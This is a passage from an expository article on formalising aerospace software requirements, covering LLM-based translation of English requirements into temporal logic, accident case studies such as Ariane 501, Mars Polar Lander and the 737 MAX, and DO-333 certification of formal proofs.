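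FRET is designed to prevent such misreadings by showing a plain-English explanation, a timing diagram and a simulator beside each sentence. Even the NASA team needed the simulator to notice the mistake in its first roll-hold rule.

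## Turning English requirements into formal ones with language models

If large language models could translate ordinary English into correct formulas, engineers would not have to learn temporal logic or a restricted language such as FRETish. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) divides research on automatic translation into three generations. The first used classifiers to match sentences to the patterns in Dwyer's catalogue. The second trained smaller language models on pairs of English sentences and formulas. The third prompts a large general-purpose model with instructions and often a few examples.

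### Why direct translation fails on industrial documents

Translation tools do well on short, regular sentences. In *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), Ma, Wen and colleagues found that IBM Research's NL2LTL translator matched the reference formula about 90% of the time on three public collections of such sentences. On 112 requirements from two spacecraft systems, it matched 55%, and OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-4o matched 44% when simply asked for a formula. The spacecraft requirements were almost three times as long as the public sentences, and 63% of them had at least two layers of nested logic, compared with 10% of the public ones.

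Length and nesting make requirements hard to formalise, and an industrial requirement also rarely contains all the information needed. A sentence may mention "the BeiDou signal" while a table elsewhere in the document gives the variable, `flagBD`. A model given only the sentence has to invent a name. Jargon and abbreviations make this worse, because one satellite program can contain both `flagSP` and `flagSPS`, which mean different things.

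Timing is often implicit too. Phrases such as "will be set" and "unless" affect which temporal operator is right but don't specify it. In Ma and colleagues' test, GPT-4o picked out 98.5% of the basic facts in the 112 spacecraft requirements but combined them into a correct formula for only 49 of the requirements.

### A structured sentence first, then fixed rules

The common remedy is to have the language model rewrite the requirement in a structured form, with separate fields for the mode, condition, timing and response. An ordinary program then translates that form into logic by fixed rules, much as FRET does with FRETish.

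The second step cannot produce an invalid formula and always gives the same result for the same input. The model can still mistranslate the English in the first step, but an engineer can look for the mistake in a readable sentence instead of a formula. A fairly small set of templates covers most requirements. Mavridou and colleagues found that five templates accounted for 70% of the 334 probabilistic and related requirements they expressed in FRETish, although covering all 334 took 43.

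### AeroReq2LTL on a satellite's Sun-search program

AeroReq2LTL, a tool published in April 2026, combines templates with a dictionary of technical terms. Its developers took nine packages of control software for low-Earth-orbit satellites and built the dictionary from eight of them. The tool extracted 427 requirements and 635 terms, and aerospace engineers corrected the links between terms and variables. When the tool reads a new document, it also reads that document's interface tables, which override the dictionary if the two disagree.

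The test used the ninth package, whose software finds the Sun when a satellite has lost track of its orientation, so that the solar panels can work again. The 38-page requirements document contains 79 requirements. Experts wrote reference formulas for 76 of them and judged the other three to be high-level summaries with no behaviour over time to check.

Using GPT-4o, the tool produced 67 correct formulas and 9 wrong ones. It also produced 3 spurious formulas, meaning formulas for statements that should not have one. It missed no requirement. Precision is the share of the tool's formulas that are correct, and recall is the share of formalisable requirements that it got right:

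- Precision = 67 / (67 + 9 + 3) = 67 / 79 = 85%
- Recall = 67 / 76 = 88%

The number of spurious formulas equals the number of statements that the experts judged untranslatable, so the tool wrote a formula for every statement in the document. An engineer therefore cannot rely on it to identify requirements that are too vague to formalise.

The developers compared the tool with three other ways of using GPT-4o, and with versions of itself that lacked one component:

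| Method | Correct | Wrong | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request for a formula | 27 | 49 | 35% | 36% |
| NL2LTL | 37 | 39 | 49% | 49% |
| NL2SPEC, which builds the formula in stages | 46 | 30 | 61% | 61% |
| AeroReq2LTL | 67 | 9 | 85% | 88% |
| AeroReq2LTL without the dictionary | 53 | 23 | 69% | 70% |
| AeroReq2LTL without the templates | 41 | 35 | 52% | 54% |

Without the dictionary, the tool mostly chose wrong variables. Without the templates, it dropped conditions from the left-hand side of implications, misplaced operators such as `X`, and did worse than NL2SPEC. The structure mattered more than the choice of model. With the older GPT-3.5, AeroReq2LTL still got 59 formulas right, more than any competing tool did with GPT-4o.

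The comparison somewhat favours AeroReq2LTL, because it had access to the interface tables while the other methods had only the sentences. The scorers partly compensated by accepting other variable names from those methods. All the results come from a single program.

### Req39 and the loss of the BeiDou signal

Requirement 39 concerns BeiDou, China's satellite navigation system. If the signal is unavailable for more than 12.8 seconds in inertial navigation mode, the navigation computer must make an immediate transition to the star tracker, which works out the satellite's orientation from the stars. AeroReq2LTL first finds the variables in the interface table, and the language model then fills in a template:

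| Part of the template | Content |
|---|---|
| Mode | `subMode = INM` |
| Component | the navigation computer |
| Timing | immediately |
| Condition | `flagBD = FALSE` and `deTCount > 12.8` |
| Response | `flagSTS = TRUE` |

The fixed rules translate "immediately" as "in the same step", so they add no temporal operator to the response:

`G((subMode = INM ∧ flagBD = FALSE ∧ deTCount > 12.8) → flagSTS = TRUE)`

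A tool that works from the text alone, such as NL2SPEC, typically gives `G((a ∧ b) → F c)`. This formula doesn't state the 12.8 seconds explicitly, because the duration is folded into the symbol `a`. It also replaces "immediately" with `F`, which means "eventually", so a satellite that waited a day before switching to the star tracker would satisfy it.

The better formula still needs careful review. In the English requirement, the computer must initiate a transition, while the formula requires the star tracker flag to be true in the same 128-millisecond cycle. The formula also relies on `deTCount` to measure how long the signal has been missing. If a bug stopped that timer, the condition would never become true, so the requirement would hold vacuously.

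People also make mistakes with such details. The AeroReq2LTL paper shows the 44.8-second threshold from another requirement with one inequality sign in a figure and the opposite sign in the text.

The developers then checked the satellite software against the 67 formulas that experts had marked as correct. One tool explored paths through the program, a debugger recorded the resulting traces, and a third tool evaluated each formula on them. Sixty-three formulas passed, and the other four concerned gyroscope data and attitude determination. The check covers only the recorded traces, so it is not exhaustive. Because it used only formulas already marked as correct, it also does not show whether traces would expose an incorrect one.

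### Req2LTL and the value of small steps

Req2LTL, the tool that Ma and colleagues tested on the 112 spacecraft requirements, came from an overlapping team a few months earlier. Its language model turns each requirement into a tree. The model first identifies what governs the whole sentence, such as a mode, and then splits the rest into smaller clauses until each states a single fact about one variable. Fixed rules check the tree and convert it into LTL.

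With GPT-4o, Req2LTL got 99 formulas (88.4%) right, compared with 65.2% for the best rival. Its accuracy fell to 65.2% without the intermediate tree, and to 58.9% when the model had to write the whole tree at once. An intermediate form therefore seems to help only if the model builds it in small steps.

All 13 errors came from requirements that were ambiguous or left something out. One required a control system to start adjusting its heading "as soon as possible" after a command. The model chose `F`, while the experts wanted `X`. An engineer can correct this by changing one node in a diagram of the tree. Experts repaired all 13 formulas within 10 minutes, though that time appears to cover only the repairs. They had already found the errors by comparing the output with reference formulas, which a real project would not have.

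The researchers excluded requirements with explicit time limits, such as a response within 5 seconds, because in their view plain LTL cannot express them. Engineers can often write such a limit as a chain of `X` operators, but a language model may get the chain wrong.

### Counting seconds at GE Aerospace

*Transforming Natural Language Requirements to Formalism Using LLMs*, by Meng, Lorch and colleagues, describes a translator from GE Aerospace. The tool first replaces the details of a sentence with placeholders, leaving a skeleton such as "If P1, then eventually P2". A language model, Mistral 7B, translates the skeleton, and the tool then matches each placeholder to a term in the project's glossary. The model is small enough to run on a single graphics card, so a company can keep its documents in-house.

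The team tested the translator on 19 landing-gear requirements. Nine translations were perfect, eight had one fault and two were wrong. All eight with one fault contained the phrase "more than N seconds", and both wrong ones also involved durations.

With one step per second, "closed for more than 7 seconds" requires the door to be closed at each of the next eight steps. The model wrote a clause for every step except the seventh. Giving it another worked example did not help. A larger model would probably count better, but a fixed rule that expands the phrase would never miscount.

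The test was easier than real use would be because a researcher who knew temporal logic had first reworded the requirements, for example by replacing "the three doors" with the names of the individual doors.

### A language model in place of NASA's pipeline

In *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models*, Wang, Farrell and colleagues (2025) returned to the Lockheed Martin challenge problems. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet each English requirement and the C code generated from the Simulink model. Claude wrote a semi-formal version of the requirement and then an assertion in C, without fixed translation rules. ESBMC, a model checker for C programs, searched for violations up to a limited number of steps.

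Of the 58 properties, 46 were logically equivalent to those NASA's team had written by hand for FRET and CoCoSim. That team had expressed only 54 of the 58, so some of the other 12 had no manual version to match. The rest included two misreadings and two missing assumptions. One assumption Claude missed was that an aircraft weighs more than zero, which NASA's engineers had added although the document never mentions it.

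Claude's version also exposed an error in one manual model, where someone had connected a constant 0 instead of a 1, so the check ignored inputs above 50. Because ESBMC models floating-point rounding, it also found that a routine meant to choose the middle of three sensor readings could choose the wrong one if another reading was very large.

Both methods completed verification for only 27 of the 58 requirements, mostly because of limits in the model checkers. Thirteen of these belong to the pull-up autopilot, which the researchers had used for training examples. NASA's formal versions had also been public since 2020, so Claude may have seen them in training. The 79% agreement is therefore probably higher than it would be on an unfamiliar project.

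### What counts as a correct translation

The simplest way to score a formula is to compare its text with a reference. BLEU, a measure borrowed from machine translation, counts the short runs of symbols that two texts share. It is a poor guide to meaning, since replacing `G` with `F` changes the meaning of a formula but only one symbol. In Ma and colleagues' test, the formulas GPT-4o wrote in response to direct requests scored 0.76 out of 1 on BLEU, although fewer than half were right.

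Text comparison can also underrate correct translations, because equivalent formulas such as `G ¬p` and `¬F p` are written differently. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) reports that purely syntactic scores understate the quality of translations, especially those by large commercial models.

A better criterion is logical equivalence. In *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026) count a translation as correct if it is true of exactly the same traces as the intended formula. Their translator for robots picks each part of a formula from a fixed list of options, so its output is always well formed, but they point out that it can still have the wrong meaning.

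Equivalence is only as good as the reference formula. One landing-gear requirement in the GE study allows the valves that move the gear to operate in normal mode only when all three doors are open. The translation that received a perfect score has this form for the extension valve, with `open` standing for all three doors:

`G(¬extend U (normal ∧ open))`

Because `U` requires its right-hand side to become true eventually, and `G` applies that requirement at every step, the doors would have to keep opening forever. An aircraft parked with its doors shut would violate the formula. The formula also forbids extending the gear outside normal mode, a restriction that isn't in the English sentence. `G((normal ∧ extend) → open)` is closer to the English.

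A Req2LTL reference formula has a similar flaw. It translates "unless" as `U`, so a spacecraft that never meets the exception would violate the requirement. Published accuracy figures therefore measure agreement with the experts, who can also be wrong.

### Results with newer models

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are now well behind the best models. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) tested six later models on 15 requirements from seven public documents. Each model saw two worked examples and translated every requirement five times in separate sessions. A person judged all 450 formulas.

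They report pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right. If *c* of *n* attempts were correct, then:

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. With two correct attempts out of five, pass@1 is 40% and pass@3 is 90%. The last column of the table shows the share of pairs of attempts with the same structure.

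| Model | pass@1 | pass@5 | Matching pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 83% | 93% | 37% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 81% | 93% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75% | 87% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73% | 93% | 41% |
| Llama 3.3 Nemotron Super 49B | 69% | 93% | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini | 63% | 87% | 43% |

Pass@1 matters most in practice, because choosing the right formula out of five requires someone who can read temporal logic. GPT-5.2 had the best pass@1 score but the least consistent output, partly because it expressed the same meaning in different ways.

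The hardest requirement allowed a manual override except under two conditions, `e` and `h`. The models translated it correctly only 17% of the time. A typical wrong answer was `G((a ∧ ¬e ∧ ¬h) → X p)`, where `a` means that automatic mode is active and `p` that an override is permitted. This formula requires an override to be permitted when neither condition holds, but it lacks the rule that forbids one when either does, `G((e ∨ h) → ¬p)`.

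These scores are much higher than the 36% to 44% that GPT-4o achieved by direct translation on spacecraft requirements, but the tests are too different to show how much the models have improved. The 15 requirements did not depend on interface tables, and the models could define their own propositions. All six models date from 2025, so current ones may do better, but even a more capable model would need the interface table to match "the BeiDou signal" to `flagBD`.

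### What a 12% error rate means for reviewers

According to AeroReq2LTL's developers, a complete aerospace system often has more than 1,000 behavioural requirements. If 12% of the formulas for 1,000 requirements were wrong, engineers would have to review all 1,000 because nothing would identify the 120 wrong ones. Even if they caught 90% of the errors, 12 wrong formulas would remain.

The tool therefore saves time on writing formulas but not on checking them, which can take longer. Mavridou and colleagues, for example, held long discussions with RTX to confirm that the formal versions matched what the company meant.

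Whether an error makes a formula too strict or too weak also matters. If the formula is too strict, the model checker will probably return a counterexample and an engineer will investigate, but if it is too weak, the proof may succeed and nobody will have a reason to look again. Turning "immediately" into "eventually" makes a formula too weak, and Ma and colleagues observe that language models tend to fall back on `F` ("eventually") when the English gives no clear timing. *AuXSpec* (2026) gives an example from program specifications, where human review alone found 9 of the 14 errors in a set of 300 problems, after someone had already proved a theorem about each wrong statement.

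Human review is not reliable either. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people whether sets of temporal logic constraints would keep an agent safe and let it finish its task in a simple game. On average, they were right 45% of the time, and they tended to accept wrong specifications. Some participants had no background in formal methods, and the game was not an engineering task, so the figure does not apply directly to aerospace reviewers. The tendency to accept wrong specifications is still a concern when most of the formulas under review are correct.

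Several tools try to make review easier by translating the formula back into English. In *claimcheck* (Amster and Baker, 2026), one model translates the formula without seeing the original requirement, and a second model compares the translation with the requirement. Because models can make mistakes, GE's translator also uses fixed rules to produce a clumsier English version, with brackets to show how the parts fit together.

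Another approach is to formalise each requirement several times and use a solver to check whether the results agree. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) describes a test on 64 requirements for a dialysis machine. The method flagged 12 as ambiguous, and after clarification the formulas for each of them agreed. Reviewers could start with the flagged requirements, but they would still have to check the rest, because formulas that share a mistake can agree. In Newcomb and Ochoa's test, different models repeatedly made the same mistake about the manual override.

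## Whether the formal specification says what was meant

A reviewer can compare a formula with the English sentence it came from, but that sentence may be wrong. Engineers therefore distinguish verification, which shows that software meets its specification, from validation, which shows that the specification is right. Model checkers and provers do verification, but validation still depends on people, with help from several tools.

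### Why a proof alone cannot establish safety

The argument has four premises:

1. A proof shows that a program or model meets its specification as long as certain assumptions hold, for example about the sensors, the processor and the crew.
2. What people want from an aircraft is informal. It exists in English documents and in engineers' heads, and it concerns physical things such as air, metal and pilots.
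3. A proof can only relate formal statements to each other. Whether a formal statement matches an informal intention is a matter of judgement.
4. The aircraft is safe only if the specification matches a sound intention and the assumptions are true of the real world.

It follows that no proof establishes safety without human judgement and evidence about the world.

Some evidence supports the second premise. Mendoza and colleagues asked three experts to list every reasonable formal reading of requirements that other researchers had already formalised. For 15 aviation requirements from Lockheed Martin, they accepted up to 20 different readings of a single requirement.

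The third premise is easier to dispute. An engineer could derive the software's specification from a more general formal one, such as "the aircraft never flies into the ground", and prove that the derivation is correct. This helps because people can judge one short statement more reliably than hundreds of detailed ones. But the proof would need formal descriptions of the aerodynamics, the sensors and the pilots, and someone would have to judge whether each is accurate.

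Testing has the same limit, because testers take their expected results from the requirements.

### Finding faults by writing requirements formally

Supporters of formal methods reply that writing a formal specification is itself a good way to validate requirements, and that it works before any code exists. Tribble and colleagues, for example, revised almost all of their English requirements while checking a model of a flight guidance system.

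NASA researchers had a similar experience with a concept for an electric aircraft that takes off on lifting rotors and cruises on its wings, with a propeller at the back. In *Authoring, Analyzing, and Monitoring Requirements for a Lift-Plus-Cruise Aircraft*, Pressburger, Katis and colleagues describe writing 53 requirements in FRETish from informal diagrams while other researchers were still refining the controls. The work took eight months part-time.

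The diagrams showed four lift modes, from wing-borne at high speed to thrust-borne at low speed, with two mixed modes in between. The team wrote a requirement for each change of mode. For example, if the airspeed drops to 90 knots or less in wing-borne mode, the aircraft must be in semi-wing-borne mode one step later.

The analysis tool produced a trace in which the aircraft went straight from wing-borne to thrust-borne mode at about 120 knots, although thrust-borne mode is meant for ground speeds of 20 knots or less. The trace satisfied all the requirements, which had looked complete, because none of them specified what should happen when no condition for changing mode applied, so any mode was allowed. The team added "stay" requirements, which keep the aircraft in its current mode until one of those conditions holds.

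Most engineers and programmers reading the diagram would probably have assumed that the aircraft stays in its mode. The study does not show that the omission would have reached the code, or that a careful review without formal logic would have missed it.

### Ariane 501

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *ARIANE 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. The rocket carried two identical units running software almost unchanged from Ariane 4.

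Part of that software aligned the units before launch. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off because of a feature for restarting an interrupted countdown. Ariane 5 did not need the feature, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times faster than Ariane 4, so a number related to that velocity became too large to convert to an integer, and the conversion raised an error.

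The specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any such error. The designers had been thinking of random hardware faults, which a backup unit can handle. But both units ran the same software, so they failed within about 0.05 seconds of each other. The main computer then read diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data and swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

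A proof that the software met its written requirements would not have prevented the Ariane 5 failure. According to the inquiry board, the supplier "was only following the specification given to it". The project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of that specification, so anyone proving or testing the software against it would not have known what velocities to expect. The board believes that a ground test with simulated Ariane 5 data would have exposed the failure.

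A proof that no run-time error can occur does not depend on the written requirements. An abstract interpreter would have raised an alarm about the conversion unless someone gave it a limit on the velocity. A limit that suited Ariane 4 would have removed the alarm, but it would also have been recorded as a precondition. The board similarly recommended that developers state every restriction on the use of such equipment.

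Even so, an alarm might not have been enough. Engineers had already analysed the software for operations that could fail and found seven variables at risk. They protected four and left three unprotected to keep the processor's workload below 80%, reasoning that these three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. That reasoning was wrong for the horizontal variable, even though the analysis had identified its conversion as dangerous.

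### Mars Polar Lander

NASA lost contact with Mars Polar Lander as it reached Mars on 3 December 1999. *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss*, a review board report from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, concludes that the software probably shut down the descent engines 40 metres above the surface. In *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, the board's chairman, Casani (2000), called the evidence for this compelling but said that no flight data confirmed it, so other causes remained possible.

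Each of the three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground, but the sensors tended to give a false signal for a few milliseconds when the legs unfolded, about 1,500 metres up. The software read the sensors every 10 milliseconds, recorded a touchdown after two positive readings in a row, and never erased that record. At 40 metres it checked that the sensor was not stuck in the "on" position, found it working, and acted on the old record. The lander would have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second instead of 2.4.

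To prevent this, the system requirements specified that use of the sensor data "shall not begin until 12 meters above the surface", a height later changed to 40 metres. Engineers left that sentence out when they derived the software requirements. It was the last of three sentences in one numbered requirement, and the content of the first did reach the software document, so a traceability table with one row per requirement could have shown the requirement as covered.

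Whether a proof would have helped depends on which document it used. Let `td` mean that a sensor indicates touchdown, `low` that the lander has reached 40 metres, and `cut` that the software shuts down the engines. The software requirements called for a landing event based on two consecutive positive readings from a good sensor. Leaving out the check for bad sensors, one formal version is:

`H(cut → O(td ∧ Y td))`

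This formula requires two consecutive positive readings at some time before the engines stop. Adding the lost sentence gives:

`H(cut → O(low ∧ td ∧ Y(low ∧ td)))`

The likely sequence of events on Mars was roughly this:

| Event | `td` | `low` | Stored record | `cut` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legs unfold | true | false | no touchdown | false |
| 10 milliseconds later | true | false | touchdown | false |
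| Descent continues | false | false | touchdown | false |
| Lander reaches 40 metres | false | true | touchdown | true |

The trace satisfies the first formula and violates the second. A proof against the software requirements could therefore have succeeded, while a model checker working from the system requirements would have found the fault. Nobody would have had to specify the false signals in advance, because a model checker tries every sequence of sensor readings unless someone restricts it to correct ones.

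The people who reviewed the code did not know about the signals, and the engineer responsible for the sensors was not at the reviews. A test of the unfolding legs with the flight software also missed the fault, because the sensors were wired incorrectly. Technicians fixed the wiring but did not repeat the test. An engineer testing the next lander discovered the fault after pressing the touchdown button too early, letting go, and seeing the engines shut down anyway.

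### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Both accidents involved MCAS, a function Boeing had added to improve the aircraft's handling at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). MCAS lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail.

According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), MCAS acted in manual flight with the flaps retracted whenever the measured angle of attack exceeded a threshold. If the pilots countered it with their trim switches and the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again after five seconds. On the first accident flight, one sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the other, and there were more than 20 automatic nose-down commands in six minutes.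 On the second, the sensors differed by about 59 degrees.

MCAS therefore did what it was designed to do with the reading it received. Ignoring the timing, the central requirement could be written as:

`G((manual ∧ flaps_up ∧ measured_angle > threshold) → nose_down)`

A prover could have shown that the software met this requirement, and the aircraft would still have crashed. A better requirement would concern the real angle of attack:

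`G(nose_down → real_angle > threshold)`

That formula is provable only if the measured angle is assumed to equal the real one. Without that assumption, a model checker would immediately return a counterexample in which one sensor is faulty.

But Boeing already knew that MCAS could act when it should not. It had rated this hazard "major", two grades below catastrophic, partly because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond at once. Boeing tested the hazard in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. It did not simulate a faulty sensor, so the test pilots did not face the other alerts that such a fault sets off, including a shaking control column and warnings about airspeed and altitude. The accident crews did face these alerts, and the NTSB found that they did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

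Indonesia's final report on the first crash, as quoted in AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, attributes the incorrect "major" rating to the combination of these assumptions and the repeated activations. A counterexample showing repeated commands might have led someone to reconsider the rating. A proof could not have shown how quickly a crew would respond, because that depends on human behavior and can only be determined by experiments with realistic alarms.

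The certification process also made the faulty assumption hard to see. JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a team of experts from several aviation authorities, explains that certification of a modified aircraft focuses on the changes and what they affect. The angle-of-attack sensors had not changed, and MCAS did not affect them, so they received little attention even though MCAS depended on them. The FAA's *737 MAX RTS Preliminary Summary* (2021) lists MCAS's use of a single sensor and its repeated commands as the first two problems.

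### Consistency and realisability

Some faults in a specification can be found without any model or code. The check for requirements that hold only vacuously applies to each requirement separately, while other checks apply to the whole set.

A set of requirements is consistent if at least one trace satisfies all of them. It is realisable if someone could build a system that satisfies all of them whatever inputs arrive. The difference matters because a system chooses its outputs but not its inputs. Katis, Mavridou and colleagues, in *Capture, Analyze, Diagnose*, illustrate realisability with two autopilot requirements. In a simplified version, the autopilot is always in exactly one state:

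- `G(standby → X in_standby)`: if the pilot takes control, the autopilot enters its standby state at the next step.
- `G(supported → X in_transition)`: if the system is supported, the autopilot enters its transition state at the next step.

These requirements are consistent, since a trace on which neither input ever becomes true satisfies both. But they are not realisable, because the pilot may take control while the system is supported, which would require the autopilot to be in two states at once. An engineer could fix the requirements by giving the pilot's input priority.

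Both requirements in the original pair apply only when the autopilot is in its manoeuvre state, so an autopilot that never entered that state would satisfy them. Their conflict makes the set unrealisable only if the autopilot starts in the manoeuvre state or another requirement forces it to go there. A set of requirements can therefore be judged "realisable" on the basis of a system that never performs its intended function.

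A system also cannot use inputs it has not yet received. The formula `G(warning ↔ X fault)` requires a warning exactly one step before every fault. Given a complete record of faults, someone could fill in the right warnings afterwards, but no system could produce them in time.

Pressburger and colleagues used FRET to check whether the requirements for the transition from cruise to hover were realisable. The aircraft started at 120 knots, could change speed by at most 10 knots per step, and had to reach thrust-borne mode within 10 steps. The requirements were unrealisable with that deadline but realisable with 11 steps, because slowing to 20 knots takes 10 steps and the change of mode takes one more.

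They then added a wind of up to 30 knots. They expected this to make the requirements unrealisable, because a 30-knot tailwind should keep the ground speed above the 20-knot limit, but FRET reported that the requirements were still realisable. In its example trace, the airspeed had become negative, so the aircraft was flying backwards. The real design can fly backwards only slowly, to make small corrections while landing.

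When the team required the airspeed to be at least zero, the set became unrealisable even with 16 steps. Limiting the wind to 20 knots made it realisable in 13 steps, 12 to bring the airspeed to zero and one to change mode.

### Simulation

Both surprises in the aircraft study, the jump between modes and the backward flight, came from traces that satisfied the requirements. A tool that reported only "realisable" would not have shown them. The team therefore had FRET extended to display such traces. An engineer can change the values in its simulator to see which requirements fail.

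Simulation can also reveal that a correct formula doesn't suit its purpose. The team generated a monitor from the requirement that the wind always stay within 30 knots and connected it to a flight simulator. After one gust above the limit, the warning stayed on even when the wind had calmed. The past-time formula means that the wind has never exceeded the limit, so it remained false for the rest of the flight, but a pilot wants to know whether the wind is above the limit now. The team added a reset button as a temporary fix.

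A simulation covers only the situations someone thinks to try. It also usually shows one version of a requirement at a time, so an engineer may accept a trace that other, conflicting versions would also allow.

### Distinguishing traces

A distinguishing trace is one that some candidate formulas allow and others forbid. For two candidates φ₁ and φ₂, a model checker can find one by looking for a trace that satisfies:

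`(φ₁ ∧ ¬φ₂) ∨ (¬φ₁ ∧ φ₂)`

For example, the next-step reading of the Lockheed Martin requirement allows a one-step pull-up, but the latching reading does not. An engineer who cannot read temporal logic can still say whether a pull-up command lasting a tenth of a second is acceptable, and either answer rules out one of the readings.

Comparing candidates two at a time may take *n* − 1 traces to narrow *n* candidates to one. ARTEMIS, a tool Mendoza and colleagues presented in 2026, searches for traces that about half of the remaining candidates allow. Each answer then removes about half of them, so the number of traces grows roughly with log₂ *n*.

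ARTEMIS also simplifies the traces by covering one part of the requirement at a time. A language model splits the requirement into parts and suggests several structured English versions of each. For the pull-up requirement, the parts are the conditions on the pilot and the system, the sensor exceeding its limits, and "shall latch an autopilot pullup". The engineer confirms that nothing was lost or added in the split, then judges the traces for each part. The traces for the last part show only whether the pull-up is on, and three of them were enough to choose among its nine candidate versions.

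### How well ARTEMIS works

Mendoza and colleagues tested the tool on 218 requirements from five collections:

| Source of the requirements | Number |
|---|---|
| Medical ventilator | 121 |
| Robots for nuclear work | 46 |
| Indoor positioning system | 22 |
| Driving, robotics and electronics | 14 |
| Lockheed Martin aviation problems | 15 |

The first test measured how well each method translated requirements into formulas. Each method produced ten formulas per requirement and succeeded if at least one was equivalent to a formula that experts considered plausible. ARTEMIS succeeded 1.57 times as often as the best competing method with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 1.43 times as often with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. On the 15 aviation requirements, these ratios were only 1.25 and 1.08, and 15 requirements are too few to support a firm conclusion about aircraft software.

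The second test counted the traces a user would have to inspect. ARTEMIS never needed more than 11 for one requirement, while LTLTalk, an earlier tool that compares candidates in pairs, needed up to 93. The average reduction was much smaller, a factor of 1.74, because many requirements had few candidates.

In the second test, a program rather than a person accepted or rejected each trace according to an expert's formula, so it never made a mistake. A real engineer who misjudges one trace may eliminate the right formula. If engineers judged each trace correctly 95% of the time, and their errors were independent, they would judge 11 traces without a mistake only 57% of the time, and 93 traces less than 1% of the time. Asking about fewer traces should therefore improve accuracy as well as save time. Mendoza and colleagues did not measure how often real engineers make mistakes.

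The right formula must also be among the candidates. For 14% of the requirements, Gemini produced no plausible formula in 1,000 attempts. The researchers added the experts' formulas to the candidates before counting traces, so a correct one was always available. In a real project, every candidate could be wrong, and the engineer's answers could still narrow the list to one formula that is consistent with all of them.

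### When a set of properties is complete

All these methods examine written requirements, so missing ones, like the "stay" requirements, are harder to find. Under DO-333, developers should address completeness when they replace certain tests with proofs, but researchers have no general criterion for when a set of properties is complete.

A limited version of this question is easy to check. For each mode in a specification like the aircraft's, the conditions for leaving or staying should together cover every case. In wing-borne mode, for example, a condition for "at most 90 knots" needs another for "above 90 knots" to cover all speeds. A solver can confirm this automatically, but only for the variables in the specification, so it cannot detect that the wind should have been included.

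Under a much stronger definition, a set would be complete if it determined every output for every sequence of inputs. Such a set would be a second design, as long and as hard to review as the first. It would also remove harmless choices that engineers usually leave to the programmer. It could still be wrong, as the Ariane specification was, even though that specification stated exactly what the unit should do after an error.

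Another approach is to change the model deliberately and rerun the proofs. If the altered model still satisfies every property, either the change was harmless or no property covers that behaviour. This would reveal, for example, that a specification allows a touchdown record to persist until the engines are armed. The approach works less well when the model and the properties omit the same thing. If neither includes a second angle-of-attack sensor, changing the existing logic will not reveal that the two sensors should be compared.

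Engineers therefore usually look for missing properties outside the specification. After the loss of Mars Polar Lander, JPL's reviewers recommended identifying every hardware input to the software's decisions and documenting how each one behaves. The safety properties that Tribble and colleagues checked came from a study of possible hazards. If such a study overlooks a hazard, every proof may still succeed, and the results will not show that a property is missing.

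## When a proof can replace a test in aircraft approval

A manufacturer that proves part of its software correct saves little if it still has to run every test. The saving depends on certification credit, an authority's acceptance that a piece of evidence meets an objective. DO-333, the formal methods supplement published with DO-178C in December 2011, sets out when a formal analysis can earn credit that used to come from reviews or tests.

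### Formal evidence before DO-333

DO-178B, the 1992 edition, briefly mentioned formal methods as a possible alternative, but many of its objectives referred explicitly to tests. Joyce (2011), in *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C*, writes that the applicant alone had to convince the authority that a proof deserved credit. One user of the standard complained that there were no objective criteria for evaluating a formal methods project. Airbus got credit for its proofs on the A380, but persuading the authorities was apparently "not a trivial matter".

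Rockwell Collins' *Formal Methods and DO 178C* (2012) illustrates the difficulty with an applicant who names a verification tool, gives reasons for trusting it, and argues that the 1,000 tests run with it are sufficient. The test results come last, "almost incidentally". DO-178B supplied coverage measures to support the claim that tests were sufficient, but it had nothing equivalent for proofs.

RTCA and EUROCAE decided in 2005 to set up a group on formal methods. Its members included Joyce and staff from the FAA, EASA, Airbus, Dassault and Rockwell Collins. The group's supplement follows the main standard almost paragraph by paragraph and describes only what changes. A developer can use formal analysis for a few objectives or most of them. A developer who writes requirements formally but doesn't seek certification credit for analysing them can ignore the supplement.

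### What the developer has to show

Four members of the group described the planned rules in 2010. According to Brown, Delseny and colleagues, in *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*, a developer seeking credit for a formal analysis has to show that:

- the notation has precise, mathematically defined syntax and semantics;
- the analysis method is sound;
- every assumption is on record and justified, for example about the range of an input or the behaviour of the target computer;
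- each formal requirement faithfully represents the informal one it came from.

The soundness condition rules out some useful analyses. Rockwell Collins, for example, could not have claimed credit for the effector blender properties for which it found no violation, because its analysis used scaled integers, which made it unsound. Even a sound method can give a false result if the tool has a bug or the engineer adds a wrong axiom. Joyce asks what an applicant should give an authority as objective evidence of soundness. The supplement does not specify this because it has to suit every kind of formal method.

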